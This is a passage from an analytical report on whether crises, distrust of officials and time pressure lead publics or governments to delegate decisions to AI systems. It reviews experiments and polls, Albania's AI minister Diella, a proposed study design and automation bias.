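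Dolan's report that perceived disorder increases support for authoritarian leaders is based on Neerdaels, Teymoori and colleagues (2024). *When lack of control leads to uncertainty* proposes that people who see society breaking down come to feel that they have no influence over politics, and that after repeated failures to influence it, they stop understanding how politics works or what it means. In this account, authoritarianism then appeals to them because it promises order, meaning and a strong leader to follow. The paper is about political control, whereas Kay and colleagues manipulated control over events in people's own lives. Someone can manage their own affairs well and still feel powerless over the government.

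Neerdaels and colleagues first looked for this sequence in a representative 2006 survey of 1,504 Germans. People who perceived more anomie felt more powerless and more uncertain, and those feelings were associated with support for authoritarian values. Dolan explains that the path through both feelings was small but statistically significant, and that no significant direct link between anomie and authoritarianism remained once the researchers accounted for it. A path through three links is usually weak even if each link is reasonably strong, because the effects are multiplied. Three standardised effects of 0.3, for example, would give 0.027.

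They then ran three preregistered experiments with 846 Americans in total, one for each link:

| What participants read | What changed |
|---|---|
| A future United States with eroding morals, ineffective leaders and declining cohesion | More political powerlessness and more support for authoritarianism |
| A society in which they had no influence over the government | More political uncertainty |
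| A text designed to make politics seem uncertain | More support for authoritarianism, including a strong leader who might bypass democratic principles |

The comparison groups read about the opposite situation, and the experiment on social breakdown also had a neutral group, which read about architecture.

These results are good evidence that reading about social breakdown can increase support for authoritarianism, at least for a few minutes. They are weaker evidence for the full sequence. The researchers tested each link on different people, so they didn't follow anyone from disorder through powerlessness to uncertainty. In the experiment on social breakdown, powerlessness and authoritarianism both rose, but neither necessarily caused the other. The text described ineffective leaders, which alone might make a reader want a stronger one. The researchers did compare their sequence with alternatives,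 including reverse causation, and found that theirs fitted the data better. A more demanding test would interrupt the sequence by giving people who had just read about social breakdown some real influence over a political decision. If the sequence is right, their support for authoritarianism should then fall.

Other research supports parts of the sequence. *Study provides first evidence of a causal link between perceived moral division* (Dolan, 2022) reports that people who see their society as morally divided support strong leaders more, and that a perceived breakdown of society plays a key role. *Dangerous Worldview and Perceived Sociopolitical Control* (Torres-Vega, Ruiz and Moya, 2021) reports two correlational studies, with 185 and 413 participants, in which people who saw the world as dangerous were more authoritarian. A feeling of having little influence over society and politics partly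 accounted for the link. In a German survey by Dilling (2025), however, believing that one controls one's own life was also directly linked to right-wing authoritarianism, which compensatory control theory would not predict.

If uncertainty is the last step before authoritarianism, a government could try to reduce it without giving anyone more power. In *How Voter Support for Authoritarianism Is Linked to Political Anomie*, Troester, one of the researchers, recommends that leaders explain what they are doing and which values guide them. He criticises the former German chancellor Olaf Scholz for communicating too little. The experiments did not test whether explanations help, so his advice is a reasonable guess. If it is right, ministers in the country with the failing grid who explained the blackouts clearly might face less demand for emergency powers than ministers who said nothing, even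 if the blackouts lasted just as long.

### Turning to the group instead

Two rival theories start from the premise that people dislike losing control or being uncertain, but differ on where people then turn. Uncertainty-identity theory, developed by the social psychologist Michael Hogg, concerns people's uncertainty about themselves and their place in the world. Belonging to a group reduces this uncertainty by giving them an identity and norms for how to behave. Groups with sharp boundaries, uniform beliefs and firm leaders reduce it most, so they become more attractive when people feel uncertain. On this theory, people would want a leader who is recognisably one of their own. An AI system is not one of them, though they might accept one that their own side had built and their rivals rejected.

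In group-based control theory, people who lose control as individuals try to regain it by acting together. Rodríguez-López, de Lemus and colleagues (2022), in *Political change as group-based control*, explain that people fall back on defending the existing order only when acting as a group seems futile. Their predictions for a country in crisis are therefore nearly the opposite of Kay's. They expect people who feel powerless to turn against the established parties if those parties seem unable to act for the nation.

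They tested this in five experiments, four in Spain and one in France, in the aftermath of the 2008 economic crisis. In one, a week before the 2015 regional elections in Andalusia, Spaniards read experts' opinions that the crisis was either controllable or uncontrollable, then wrote down two effects of the crisis that fitted what they had read. A third group read about sport. Support for the conservative Partido Popular averaged 23 out of 100 in the controllable group, 16 in the sport group and 10 in the uncontrollable group. The uncontrollable group also defended the Spanish political system less than the controllable group did. In four of the five experiments, reminders of low control reduced support for the main traditional conservative party.

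The Andalusian experiment was small, with 146 people recruited through social networks, and only the difference between the two crisis groups was statistically significant. Support did not change significantly for the socialist party, which had governed the region for decades, or for the two new parties, so people seem to have withdrawn support from one party without giving it to another. As in the replication of Kay's work, the texts did not significantly change how much control people felt they had over their lives. The texts may have lowered people's opinion of the party then governing Spain by suggesting that nothing could be done about the economy, and explaining that would not require a special theory of control.

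Still, the results count against the idea that people who feel powerless generally become more supportive of the existing system. Compensatory control theory can explain these results if Spaniards no longer believed the system could provide order, which the 2008 finding about trust and corruption makes plausible. But a theory that can explain both more and less support for a government is hard to test unless researchers establish beforehand how capable people think the government is.

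### Which outside power?

In the most defensible version of the theory, people turn to whichever outside power seems capable and orderly, which in a crisis may not be the government. Aarhus University's *When society feels like it is crumbling people may want bold change* describes studies in the United States and Britain on support for redistributing wealth. People who perceived more social breakdown wanted drastic change but also worried more that the government would misuse the money. They might welcome an authority that doesn't depend on politicians.

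The theory gives no reason to expect such a transfer of authority to last, however. If God and government substitute for each other, confidence in one should fall again when the other recovers. In Malaysia, belief in a controlling God was lower just two weeks after the election. People who trusted an AI system mainly because their government looked unstable might similarly lose interest in it once the government stabilized, and a serious failure by the system should send them back to human institutions.

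The outside source of order doesn't have to be a person or an institution. In *A Compensatory Control Account of Meritocracy*, Goode, Keefer and Molina found that threatening Americans' sense of control strengthened their belief that hard work guarantees success. In-Mind describes experiments in which such threats increased people's faith in scientific and social progress and made them more willing to invest in nanotechnology and stem cell research. A fake newspaper article about rapid scientific advances also led its readers to see the world as more orderly than did readers of an article that questioned those advances.

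Some of the experiments on scientific theories suggest that people will give up a good deal for predictability. After a threat to their control, participants preferred theories in which grief or dementia follows fixed stages to theories in which it develops gradually. Another study found that people see stage theories as more orderly and predictable, but less credible. In-Mind concludes that the threat pushed people towards "negative predictability over hopeful uncertainty". If that is right, frightened people might prefer an AI system that confidently forecasts three weeks of blackouts to an engineer who says that power could return tomorrow or next month. These experiments date from the same period as Kay's and also relied on brief threats to people's sense of control, so they need to be replicated before anyone relies on them heavily.

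A loss of control can also make people reject a technology. *No Control, No Consumption* found that people who felt less in control were less willing to accept genetically modified food. The paper attributes this to a greater need for structure, which makes people more sensitive to risk. The same need could therefore draw people to a technology that seems to restore order and put them off one that seems to threaten it. After an attack by hackers, AI could seem to do either. None of these experiments on science and technology offered participants a machine that would make decisions for them, and accepting one is a bigger step than wanting to fund nanotechnology.

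## How willing are people to be governed by AI in ordinary times?

In ordinary times, few people want AI to make important decisions by itself. More would let it decide if a human checked the result, and people object less when a machine clearly does better than a human would. A crisis would have to change these attitudes before a frightened public accepted AI as a stronger authority.

### Polls on human control

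In October 2026, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC published a poll of US adults. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", while 27% said "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that a similar share wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers.

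Eight in ten respondents called human control important, but the question didn't make them choose between goals, and most also called growing the economy and limiting environmental harm important. "Human control" could also mean anything from an engineer approving each order to a parliament being able to repeal a law. Someone who had the parliament in mind might be happy to let an AI system run grid shutdowns for 90 days. When voters have to choose, they tend to worry more about economic disruption than about AI falling out of human control, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*.

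Most other polls from 2026 also measure concern. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held that view in February, while 16% were unsure. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but more people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing it (33%). It also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. An AI system that ran a power grid would probably come from one of those companies, so some people might reject it because of who built it.

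An earlier poll came closer to asking who should decide. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked Americans whom they would rely on to read medical scans if AI had proved more accurate than humans. Only 3% chose AI alone, 14% chose a human alone, and 81% wanted both. Wanting both can be rational, since a second reader may catch mistakes the first misses. A patient can also ignore a scan result, so this question is more about advice than power.

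In *Support for AI in Public Administration*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026) analysed answers that 987 people in the UK and 2,157 in Japan gave in November 2024. Respondents rated their support for AI in government from 1 ("Do not support at all") to 5 ("Support completely"). For simple, routine tasks, average support was 2.72 in the UK and 3.08 in Japan. For complex tasks, it was 2.23 and 2.75. The article describes people in both countries as relatively open to AI in routine work, but this overstates support in the UK, where the average was below the scale's midpoint of 3.

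People who trusted their government more also supported AI in administration more. This counts against the idea that people who lose faith in politicians might welcome AI instead. In ordinary times, at least, distrust of a government seems to extend to the AI it uses. The link is modest, and for complex tasks in the UK it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for people's views of AI itself.

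### Aversion and appreciation

Experiments have found both algorithm aversion, a preference for human decision-makers, and algorithm appreciation, a preference for machines. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap and Bosse, 2025) attributes much of this conflict to differences in what researchers asked people to judge. People tend to accept algorithms for tasks with a clear measure of success, such as picking investments, and to resist them in matters of taste, morality or medicine. They also turn against an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Some experiments gave participants little information about how good the algorithm was, or told them more about the human, so participants who preferred the human may only have been making a sensible guess about which was more competent.

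Higher stakes seem to lower acceptance of algorithms, but answers about imagined stakes may not match what people do when the stakes are real. Schaap and Bosse therefore ran experiments with imagined stakes and with real ones, and described the human and the algorithm in equal detail.

In one experiment, British adults imagined investing part of their income through either an algorithm or a human expert. Each option had a promised return of 3% or 21%, and either gave the participant the final say or invested the money automatically. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The average was 3.75, which is not significantly different from the midpoint of 4. When the algorithm had the higher promised return and the expert the lower one, the average rose to 6.20. When the returns were reversed, it fell to 1.78. Having the final say had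 a much smaller effect, and it had no significant effect in a second experiment, in which participants invested a real pound.

A third experiment replaced investments with romantic matches, which were either 75% or 95% accurate. Here people slightly preferred the human (an average of 3.5), and the final say mattered more to them than accuracy did. (The paper's abstract gives a total of 841 participants, though the three samples it describes add up to 631.)

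Schaap and Bosse conclude that the public may adopt decision-making machines quite easily in many areas of life. Their evidence is limited. The researchers supplied the pound, so participants risked little, and someone who gives up the final say over one investment can still choose differently next time. But the results suggest that many people care less about control than about a large enough difference in outcomes.

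Running a power grid seems more like investing than dating, because the results are easy to check. But choosing which district loses power first is a question of fairness, and earlier research suggested that people would want a human to decide such questions. Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, found the opposite. In their online experiment with 212 participants, nearly all students, most participants earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting task and an intelligence puzzle. Paired participants then said whether an uninvolved person or an algorithm should redistribute their earnings. They chose the algorithm 63% to 64% of the time. The share was the same when the person had a possible reason to favour one side, so fear of bias does not seem to explain the preference.

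Yet participants rated the human decisions about a quarter of a point fairer on a seven-point scale. Part of the algorithm's problem was that 13% of its decisions followed no single principle of fairness, compared with 3% of the human ones. Participants rated such decisions much lower regardless of who had made them, but the quarter-point gap remained after the researchers accounted for this.

Some participants may have chosen the algorithm because they preferred the judgement of many people to that of one. Chugunova and Luhan truthfully told them that it used the views of several hundred people on what was fair, while the human decision-maker was a single stranger. Even so, people can evidently choose a machine in advance and then like its rulings less than a person's. A public that asked for an AI system in a crisis might come to resent it, which would make an attempt to take the power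 back more likely.

### More trust, less control

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people react when they learn about the drawbacks of delegating work to AI as well as the benefits. They analysed the answers of 1,198 people in the UK, who each read three short texts, on tax administration, welfare claims and bail assessments. Some texts described human officials doing the work, and others described AI doing routine parts of it and the benefits this brought. The rest described the same benefits but added one of three drawbacks: the state comes to depend on AI and loses its human expertise, people can't effectively challenge the AI's decisions, or nobody can see how the AI reaches them.

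People who read only about the benefits of AI rated their trust in government at 3.71 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.21 for those who read about human officials. Part of this difference was almost guaranteed, because one of the two trust items was about whether the government makes "quick and good decisions". The same texts also lowered people's sense of control by about a third of a point.

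The text about dependence had a much larger effect. Among people who read it, 81.6% felt a lack of control, compared with 45.4% of those who read about human officials. Readers of the dependence text also trusted the government less than those who read about human officials. The researchers measured lack of control by agreement with two statements, including "we are losing control over the important decisions of government". The texts about the other two drawbacks had similar effects. Depending on which drawback they read about, 66% to 71% of people wanted the state to use less AI.

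This kind of dependence is close to what turns a delegation into a surrender, so people's strong dislike of it is somewhat reassuring. But these participants objected after someone had told them about it. In the invented country with the failing grid, the legislature debates the 90-day law in public, but nobody has to announce that the grid operator has let its engineers go. Wuttke and colleagues call this risk "failure by success" because the early gains are easy to see and hide the loss of human capacity until it is hard to reverse.

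Nearly half of those who read about human officials felt a lack of control, so many people wouldn't be comparing AI with a government they felt they controlled.

### Does familiarity help?

In a Swiss survey, acceptance of AI decision-making fell between 2022 and 2023, although technology companies often expect people to accept AI as they get used to it. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, asked about 1,500 people in early 2022 and a similar number in mid-2023, after ChatGPT had appeared, how acceptable it would be for AI to make seven kinds of decision, ranging from spotting fake news to releasing prisoners. Averaged over all seven, the share answering "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.9% to 30.1%.

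They also asked about the best way to make each decision, using options close to the degrees of delegation between advice and surrender:

| Best way to decide | Early 2022 | Mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI decides, and a human checks and can intervene | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A human decides with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| A human alone | 18.0% | 25.5% |

The fall in support for AI deciding alone was too small to be statistically significant. The clearest change was that more people wanted no AI at all. ChatGPT may not have caused this change, because the survey had no comparison group and Swiss press coverage of AI also grew sharply in this period. The answers also varied a great deal with the stakes. Only about 3% would let AI decide without human oversight whether to stop a patient's therapy.

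Baumann and colleagues told respondents to think of AI systems then in use and their obvious further developments, not of superhuman machines from films. Today's systems are far more capable than those of 2023, and opinion may have changed again. Even in the second survey, respondents let AI make the decision in about a third of answers, mostly on condition that a human checked it, though this check may give the human only a nominal veto.

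A field experiment from 2023 suggests that being managed by an algorithm does little to change people's political views. Researchers hired American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online labour market, and told some that an algorithm had assigned their task and others that a member of staff had. Only some workers got the better-paid task they wanted. Days later, 1,502 of them answered a survey that seemed to come from a different employer. Having an algorithmic boss had made no detectable difference to their support for using algorithms in decisions about parole, policing or food aid, even among workers whom the algorithm had denied the better-paid task. However, workers with an algorithmic boss were less satisfied at work and put in less effort.

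Information had more influence. Some workers' task was to read experts' comments about AI, and those who read mostly positive ones were slightly more favourable to its use in policy several days later. One short job is weak evidence of how people would respond to living under an automated system for years. But if the pattern holds more widely, 90 uneventful days on the grid might change fewer minds than what ministers and newspapers said about the system.

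### From polls to emergencies

Polls give a rough idea of how far a crisis would have to move opinion. In Foa and Welzel's data, support for rule by experts was just over half before the pandemic and rose about seven points in its first year. Support for letting AI decide alone is far lower, at 3% in the American question about scans and just under 7% in the second Swiss survey. A seven-point rise would leave that a small minority view, but would bring the share who would let AI decide, with or without a human check, to about 40%. These polls asked different questions in different countries, and opinion about AI might not move as much as opinion about experts did, or even in the same direction.

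Large majorities want humans and AI to decide together, but polls don't measure how people would choose if that option were unavailable. If a grid fault leaves no time for a human check, for example, they have to choose between the machine and a probable blackout. Participants in the investment experiments mostly took the better result when the gap was large, whoever offered it. Stated preferences can also be a poor guide to behaviour in calm conditions. Schaap and Bosse cite research in which people's preference for human advice did not predict whether they used it.

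Polls also can't show whether people would act on their objections. In 2020, when the pandemic disrupted schools, the British government used an algorithm to set students' exam grades. Pickering and colleagues describe how a public outcry led the government to withdraw it quickly. The public can therefore force a government to drop an algorithm even during an emergency. But those students could compare their grades with their teachers' predictions, whereas a family that loses power for an hour when an AI runs the grid can't know whether a human engineer would have kept it on.

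## Does a crisis make people prefer AI to human decision-makers?

A crisis may make people more willing to let AI decide, but the evidence suggests that distrust of the humans in charge matters more than danger. In several experiments, people became more favorable to AI when they had reason to think human decision-makers would be biased, unfair or loyal to the other party. A large German experiment that presented a problem as a threat to national security found no such increase in support for AI. Researchers have tested whether threat increases support for AI far less than whether it increases support for strong leaders, and none of these experiments asked people to give AI a power they could not take back.

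### Choosing who gets a ventilator

*Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making* (Bigman, Yam and colleagues, 2021) reports four studies with 2,819 participants in the United States and Singapore, run during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. All participants read that hospitals were running short of equipment such as ventilators, so someone had to decide which patients got priority (triage). In the first study, participants imagined that they were severely short of breath and chose between a hospital where a doctor made the triage decisions and one where an algorithm did, on a scale from 1 (definitely the doctor's hospital) to 5 (definitely the algorithm's).

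About half of the 1,060 Americans in this study, chosen at random, also read that African Americans made up 33% of Chicago's population but 72% of its COVID-19 deaths, and that white doctors may tend to under-diagnose African American patients.

| Average preference for the algorithm (1 to 5) | Read only about shortages | Also read about racial disparities |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 2.04 | 2.77 |
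| Black participants | 2.02 | 3.09 |
| White participants | 2.06 | 2.40 |

This is a large shift for such a short text. But both groups read about the same pandemic and shortages, and only the evidence of unfairness differed. Without a group that imagined an ordinary week at the hospital, the study can't show whether danger itself makes people prefer AI. The overall average stayed below the midpoint of 3, so participants still leaned towards the doctor, though Black participants who read about the disparities were roughly indifferent.

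Telling participants that doctors are biased comes close to recommending the algorithm, and they may have guessed what the researchers expected, so the second and fourth studies left doctors' bias out. In Singapore, some of the 416 undergraduates in the study read that over 95% of the country's confirmed cases were among its lowest-paid foreign workers, who slept 12 to 20 to a room. Preference for the algorithm rose from 1.96 to 2.41. An algorithm that ranks hospital patients does nothing about crowded dormitories, so a general impression of unfairness seems to have been enough to increase the preference. The effect appeared only among students who placed themselves lower on the social ladder.

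In the fourth study, 860 Americans had to choose one hospital. The share choosing the algorithm rose from 18.8% to 26.0%, so about three-quarters still chose the doctor even after reading about racial disparities.

The later American results are also less certain. The third study used the same text as the first, with 483 people, but the effect was only half as large (2.03 to 2.39). In the third and fourth studies, the effect was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded people who had failed their checks. One check asked whether the text had mentioned disparities, a different question for people who had read about them than for those who had not, so the exclusions could have left two groups that were no longer quite comparable.

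Bigman and colleagues argue that self-interest can't fully explain the shift, because people who benefit from inequality also moved towards the algorithm. Their results give this little support. White Americans moved significantly only in the first study, and the better-off students in Singapore did not move at all. Self-interest may still explain the shift, since people who expect worse treatment from a doctor have good reason to try the hospital that uses an algorithm. But this is hard to settle, because the difference between advantaged and disadvantaged groups was not consistently significant either.

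### Energy as a weapon

Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, came closer to varying danger itself. They ran a preregistered experiment with 1,205 Germans in the summer of 2022, when Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had disrupted gas supplies. Participants read about a process for choosing wind turbine sites. An AI system proposed the sites in one version and a citizens' council did in the other, and officials had to approve them in both.

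Some participants also read a quotation from the economics minister, Robert Habeck, describing energy as a weapon. Political scientists call this securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal rules. Lünich and colleagues thought it could either increase or decrease people's preference for AI. Urgency might make people care more about quick results and less about having a say, which would favour AI. High stakes might instead make them want a person they could hold responsible.

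They found no sign of either. People thought they would have slightly less say when AI proposed the sites (about 0.2 points less on a five-point scale). They rated the two processes about equally fair and equally likely to achieve their goals, and accepted the resulting decisions about equally. The minister's warning did not detectably change any of these comparisons. Given the margins of error, it could still have helped the AI process gain up to about 0.2 points on the citizens' council. In Bigman and colleagues' first study, evidence of unfairness raised preference for the algorithm by 0.73 points on a scale of the same length, but the questions differed so much that the comparison is loose.

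The experiment was a weak test of the effect of danger because the energy crisis was already in the news and the comparison group was already uneasy. People who had not read the warning rated how large a part a national security threat played in the decision at about 2.8 out of 5 on average, compared with about 3.4 for those who had. Participants could also notice that the text mentioned a threat without feeling threatened. Lünich and colleagues suggest that the result might reflect "democratic resilience", but a small difference between the two groups' sense of threat would explain it just as well.

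Officials kept the final decision in every version, so nobody had to accept AI as an authority. Planning wind turbines also takes years, so the result is weak evidence about decisions that leave no time for a human to act.

### Distrust of whoever is in charge

Several other studies vary how people see human decision-makers without involving physical danger. Wu (2025), *External attribution to economic inequality increases algorithm preference*, reports seven experiments with 961 participants on what people blame for inequality. People who attributed it to external causes, meaning circumstances outside the control of those affected, had a stronger preference for algorithmic decisions in several settings, including healthcare and recruitment. The experiments were fairly small, averaging about 137 people each, but their results agree with those of Bigman and colleagues in that people find a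 decision-maker from outside the system more attractive when they think the system is unfair.

An American experiment involved a much larger power, setting the Federal Reserve's base interest rate. In *Ad Machina*, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025) asked about 2,500 people in the summer of 2024 whether they would support letting AI set the rate. Donald Trump had appointed the Fed's chair at the time, Jerome Powell, and Joe Biden had reappointed him, so the researchers could truthfully present Powell as either party's appointee.

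Support for AI was higher when people learned that a president from the other party had appointed Powell. An earlier conference version by DiGiuseppe, Rommel and Kern put the increase at 35% of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the median to about the 64th percentile of support. The later paper estimates an increase of over 45% among people whose view of Powell's party changed because of the information.

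This effect seems unlikely to build a lasting majority for AI. When the other party wins an election, the voters who distrusted the old government have less reason to want a machine, and the new government's opponents have more. The people who want AI most are therefore those whose party is out of power and can't delegate anything. (A government that expected to lose might still be tempted to hand a decision to AI to keep it away from its successor.)

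In the experiments in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, people preferred AI when they thought a human might be prejudiced against them, but preferred the human when the human was likely to favour them. If this is typical, people value impartiality at least partly because it benefits them, and a group that expects favours from a crisis government would have a reason to keep humans in charge.

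A survey taken during a real political crisis adds some evidence about distrust and fear. In early 2023, Israel's new right-wing government proposed reforms that would weaken the courts, and large protests followed. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* (2024) reports on a survey of 703 Jewish Israelis between 3 and 5 April that year. On a six-point scale, people on the centre and left averaged 4.58 in their fear that the government's decisions would harm them or their families, compared with 3.42 for people on the right. They also supported using AI in government decisions slightly more, at 3.14 against 2.85, though average support in both groups was below the scale's midpoint of 3.5.

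The gap in fear was more than a full point, but the gap in support for AI was less than a third of a point, and fear may not have caused it. The researchers had expected the left to be more favourable to AI anyway, because people on the left tend to be more open to new things. One survey in one country also can't separate the effect of ideology from that of dislike of the government.

Comparisons within the centre-left group are more informative. People who felt less able to influence politics supported AI more, which fits compensatory control theory's idea that people who feel powerless look for order elsewhere. The link was weak, though. Moving from the top to the bottom of the six-point scale of political influence would raise predicted support by only 0.4 points. Fear of harm from the government was not a significant predictor, but the analysis also included many overlapping measures,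 such as anxiety, anger and coldness towards the government, which could have hidden an effect of fear.

People may start to doubt officials without any new evidence about them. Researchers led by Florian Stoeckel asked more than 11,000 people in eight European countries how likely they were to face discrimination from AI and human recruiters, considered in random order, when applying for a public-sector job. According to the University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*, people who considered AI first worried more about discrimination by humans, while those who considered humans first worried less about discrimination by AI.

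The university's announcements don't give the size of these effects, and people who worry less about a machine may still not want it to decide. But if the result extends beyond hiring, just proposing an AI system for the grid could make people more critical of the engineers. In the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*, Stoeckel warns that people who want the public to accept AI could dwell on human failings instead of showing that a particular system is fair, which could make the system look better even if it hasn't improved.

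That impression may be hard to correct. Algorithms often learn from records of past human decisions and can reproduce the bias in them. *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports that explaining this to people in the context of hiring did not detectably change their views.

### Does distrust matter more than danger?

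Current evidence that people prefer AI because they distrust human decision-makers is stronger than evidence that they prefer it because of danger, but this is partly because researchers have tested distrust more often. The German experiment is the main test of danger. Its participants noticed the minister's warning, but the researchers did not measure whether it made them feel threatened. Lünich and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who felt a stronger need for leadership were more open to algorithmic decisions, as well as research in which people preferred human advisers when the risks were high.

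Some of the evidence doesn't fit the distrust explanation either. In their third study, Bigman and colleagues measured trust in doctors and found that it did not explain the shift towards the algorithm. Belief that patients should defer to doctors' authority did fall among Black participants, but this accounted for only about a tenth of their increased preference for the algorithm (0.06 of 0.55 points). In Chugunova and Luhan's experiment on sharing out earnings, the algorithm was just as popular when the human had no reason to take sides.

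People also don't generally see AI as fairer than humans. *Can AI enhance people's support for online moderation* reports six preregistered experiments, with 6,728 people in three countries, that compared AI with humans in moderating, writing and recommending online content. Participants saw humans as more just in every scenario except news recommendations, although the researchers had expected them to view AI more favourably.

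Distrust of government as a whole may even count against AI. Pickering and colleagues found that people in the UK and Japan who trusted their government less also supported its use of AI less. Wuttke and colleagues' British participants had little trust in their government, averaging 3.0 out of 7. They tended to agree that "anonymous forces" beyond their control made the decisions affecting their lives. Yet 49% wanted the government to use less AI, and only 19% wanted more. (Nearly 60% of these answers came after a text about one of AI's drawbacks, so the true appetite for AI was probably somewhat larger.)

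People may respond differently to AI that replaces officials they distrust than to AI that those officials use, which would help reconcile these findings. In the hospital and Federal Reserve experiments, the algorithm took over a decision from a person participants had been given reason to doubt. In the surveys by Pickering and by Wuttke, the government kept its power and used AI to exercise it. A citizen who suspects ministers of cutting electricity to opposition districts might welcome an independent system but reject one those ministers controlled. However, people generally seem to prefer AI as an aid. Lünich and colleagues cite several studies in which people preferred joint decisions by humans and AI to decisions by AI alone. Distrust of the humans involved would have to outweigh that preference.

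Danger could still matter indirectly, by giving people more reasons to distrust officials. Emergencies create shortages, so someone has to decide who goes without. Few people normally know or care how a grid operator would rank neighbourhoods, but after a month of blackouts, a map showing that poorer districts had lost power twice as often would be front-page news. The hospital studies involved both a shortage and evidence of unfairness, so they can't show whether unfairness would have had the same effect without the shortage.

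### Albania's AI minister

In a 2023 study by Noah Castelo, cited in the Israeli survey, people in countries with more corruption were more supportive of letting AI make decisions. Albania's government has offered AI as a remedy for distrust. In September 2025, the prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to an AI system called Diella and said that it would take over the awarding of government contracts to private firms. Rama promised that this would make tenders free of corruption, a long-standing problem in a country that hoped to join the European Union. Diella had started earlier that year as an assistant on the government's website, helping people obtain official documents.

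The law transferred less power to Diella than its title suggested. The decree creating the new government left Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, and he described the transfer of tender decisions to the system as gradual. It isn't clear that Diella has ever awarded a contract by itself. Opposition politicians protested in parliament and called the appointment unconstitutional.

In December 2025, a court placed the director and deputy director of the state agency that developed Diella under house arrest while prosecutors investigated whether they had rigged tenders. The arrests don't prove that they did, or that anyone tampered with Diella. But the case shows a weakness in using AI to get around corrupt officials. Officials still choose the system, supply its data and write the rules for who can bid, and a firm could still try to bribe whoever maintains the software.

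Albania's problem was chronic rather than an emergency, and the prime minister proposed the AI minister, Diella, without much public demand. The case is therefore better evidence that politicians see an advantage in offering AI as an incorruptible authority than that frightened citizens want it. Albania also has not surrendered control of procurement, since a later government could replace Diella with a human minister.

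### The missing experiment

A direct test would randomly assign people to a dangerous or a calm situation, then let them choose among several authorities, only one of which was an AI. For example, half the participants would read that hackers had repeatedly blacked out the power grid and would probably strike again, while the other half would read about the same grid in an ordinary month. Within each half, some would learn that officials had distributed past power cuts fairly, and others that officials had favoured their own supporters. This would separate the effect of danger from the effect of distrust of officials.

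Participants would then choose who should have the final say over shutdowns for the next 90 days: the existing government, a strong leader whom parliament could not overrule, a panel of engineers or an AI system. The descriptions would have to present the last three as equally competent, since people might otherwise choose the AI simply because it sounded faster. Participants should also rate each option separately, because fear might increase support for all of them, and a rise in support for AI would then be part of a general demand for authority. If danger raised support only for the strong leader and the engineers, threat would be increasing demand for those authorities without making people more willing to hand control to AI.

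The experiment would also need to measure whether the choice lasts. A few weeks later, researchers could tell participants that the attacks had stopped and ask whether they wanted to renew the arrangement, end it or make it permanent. They should tell some participants that ending it would mean a month of less reliable power while the operator retrained its engineers, to see how much disruption people would accept to take back control. Asking again after six months would be useful because the rise in approval for leaders during a crisis has usually faded by then.

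None of this would be especially expensive. With about 3,100 participants split equally into four groups, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of a fifth of a standard deviation in the effect of danger when officials are unfair. That sample is somewhat larger than the Federal Reserve experiment's and less than a third of the European hiring study's, although the later rounds would need extra people to replace those who dropped out.

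The main limitation would be that reading about a blackout isn't very frightening, and researchers can't ethically cause a real one. Instead, they could ask people who should decide as part of a daily survey like the one Stevens and Banducci used to study the Manchester bombing. The survey would have to include this question before an attack or blackout happened.

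## Do time pressure and rivalry lead officials to hand decisions to AI?

Officials can hand decisions to AI without any public demand, and rivalry between states probably gives them a stronger reason to do so than time pressure does. In the best experiment on time pressure, people working against a clock made more mistakes but did not rely more on AI. If a rival acts faster than people can think, however, a government may see human approval as a handicap. Even so, people seem to have made the final decisions in two emergencies of 2026 in which speed mattered a great deal.

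### Automation bias

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without enough checking. It can let a system that is only supposed to advise make the decision in practice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of the bias, acting on a machine's bad advice and failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. The paper also cites a review in which people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Officials may therefore check an AI system less as it improves, which is reasonable up to a point but leaves them poorly prepared for its rare failures.

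People under pressure also sometimes reject a machine's advice, rightly or wrongly. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) recounts how, in 1983, a Soviet computer system reported five incoming American missiles and the officer Stanislav Petrov, against procedure, declared a false alarm. He was right, as the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missiles. Two cases can't show whether people under pressure more often trust a machine when they shouldn't or reject it when they shouldn't.

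Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, used advice from AI. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft with some of its features hidden and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which could be right or wrong, and could change their answer.

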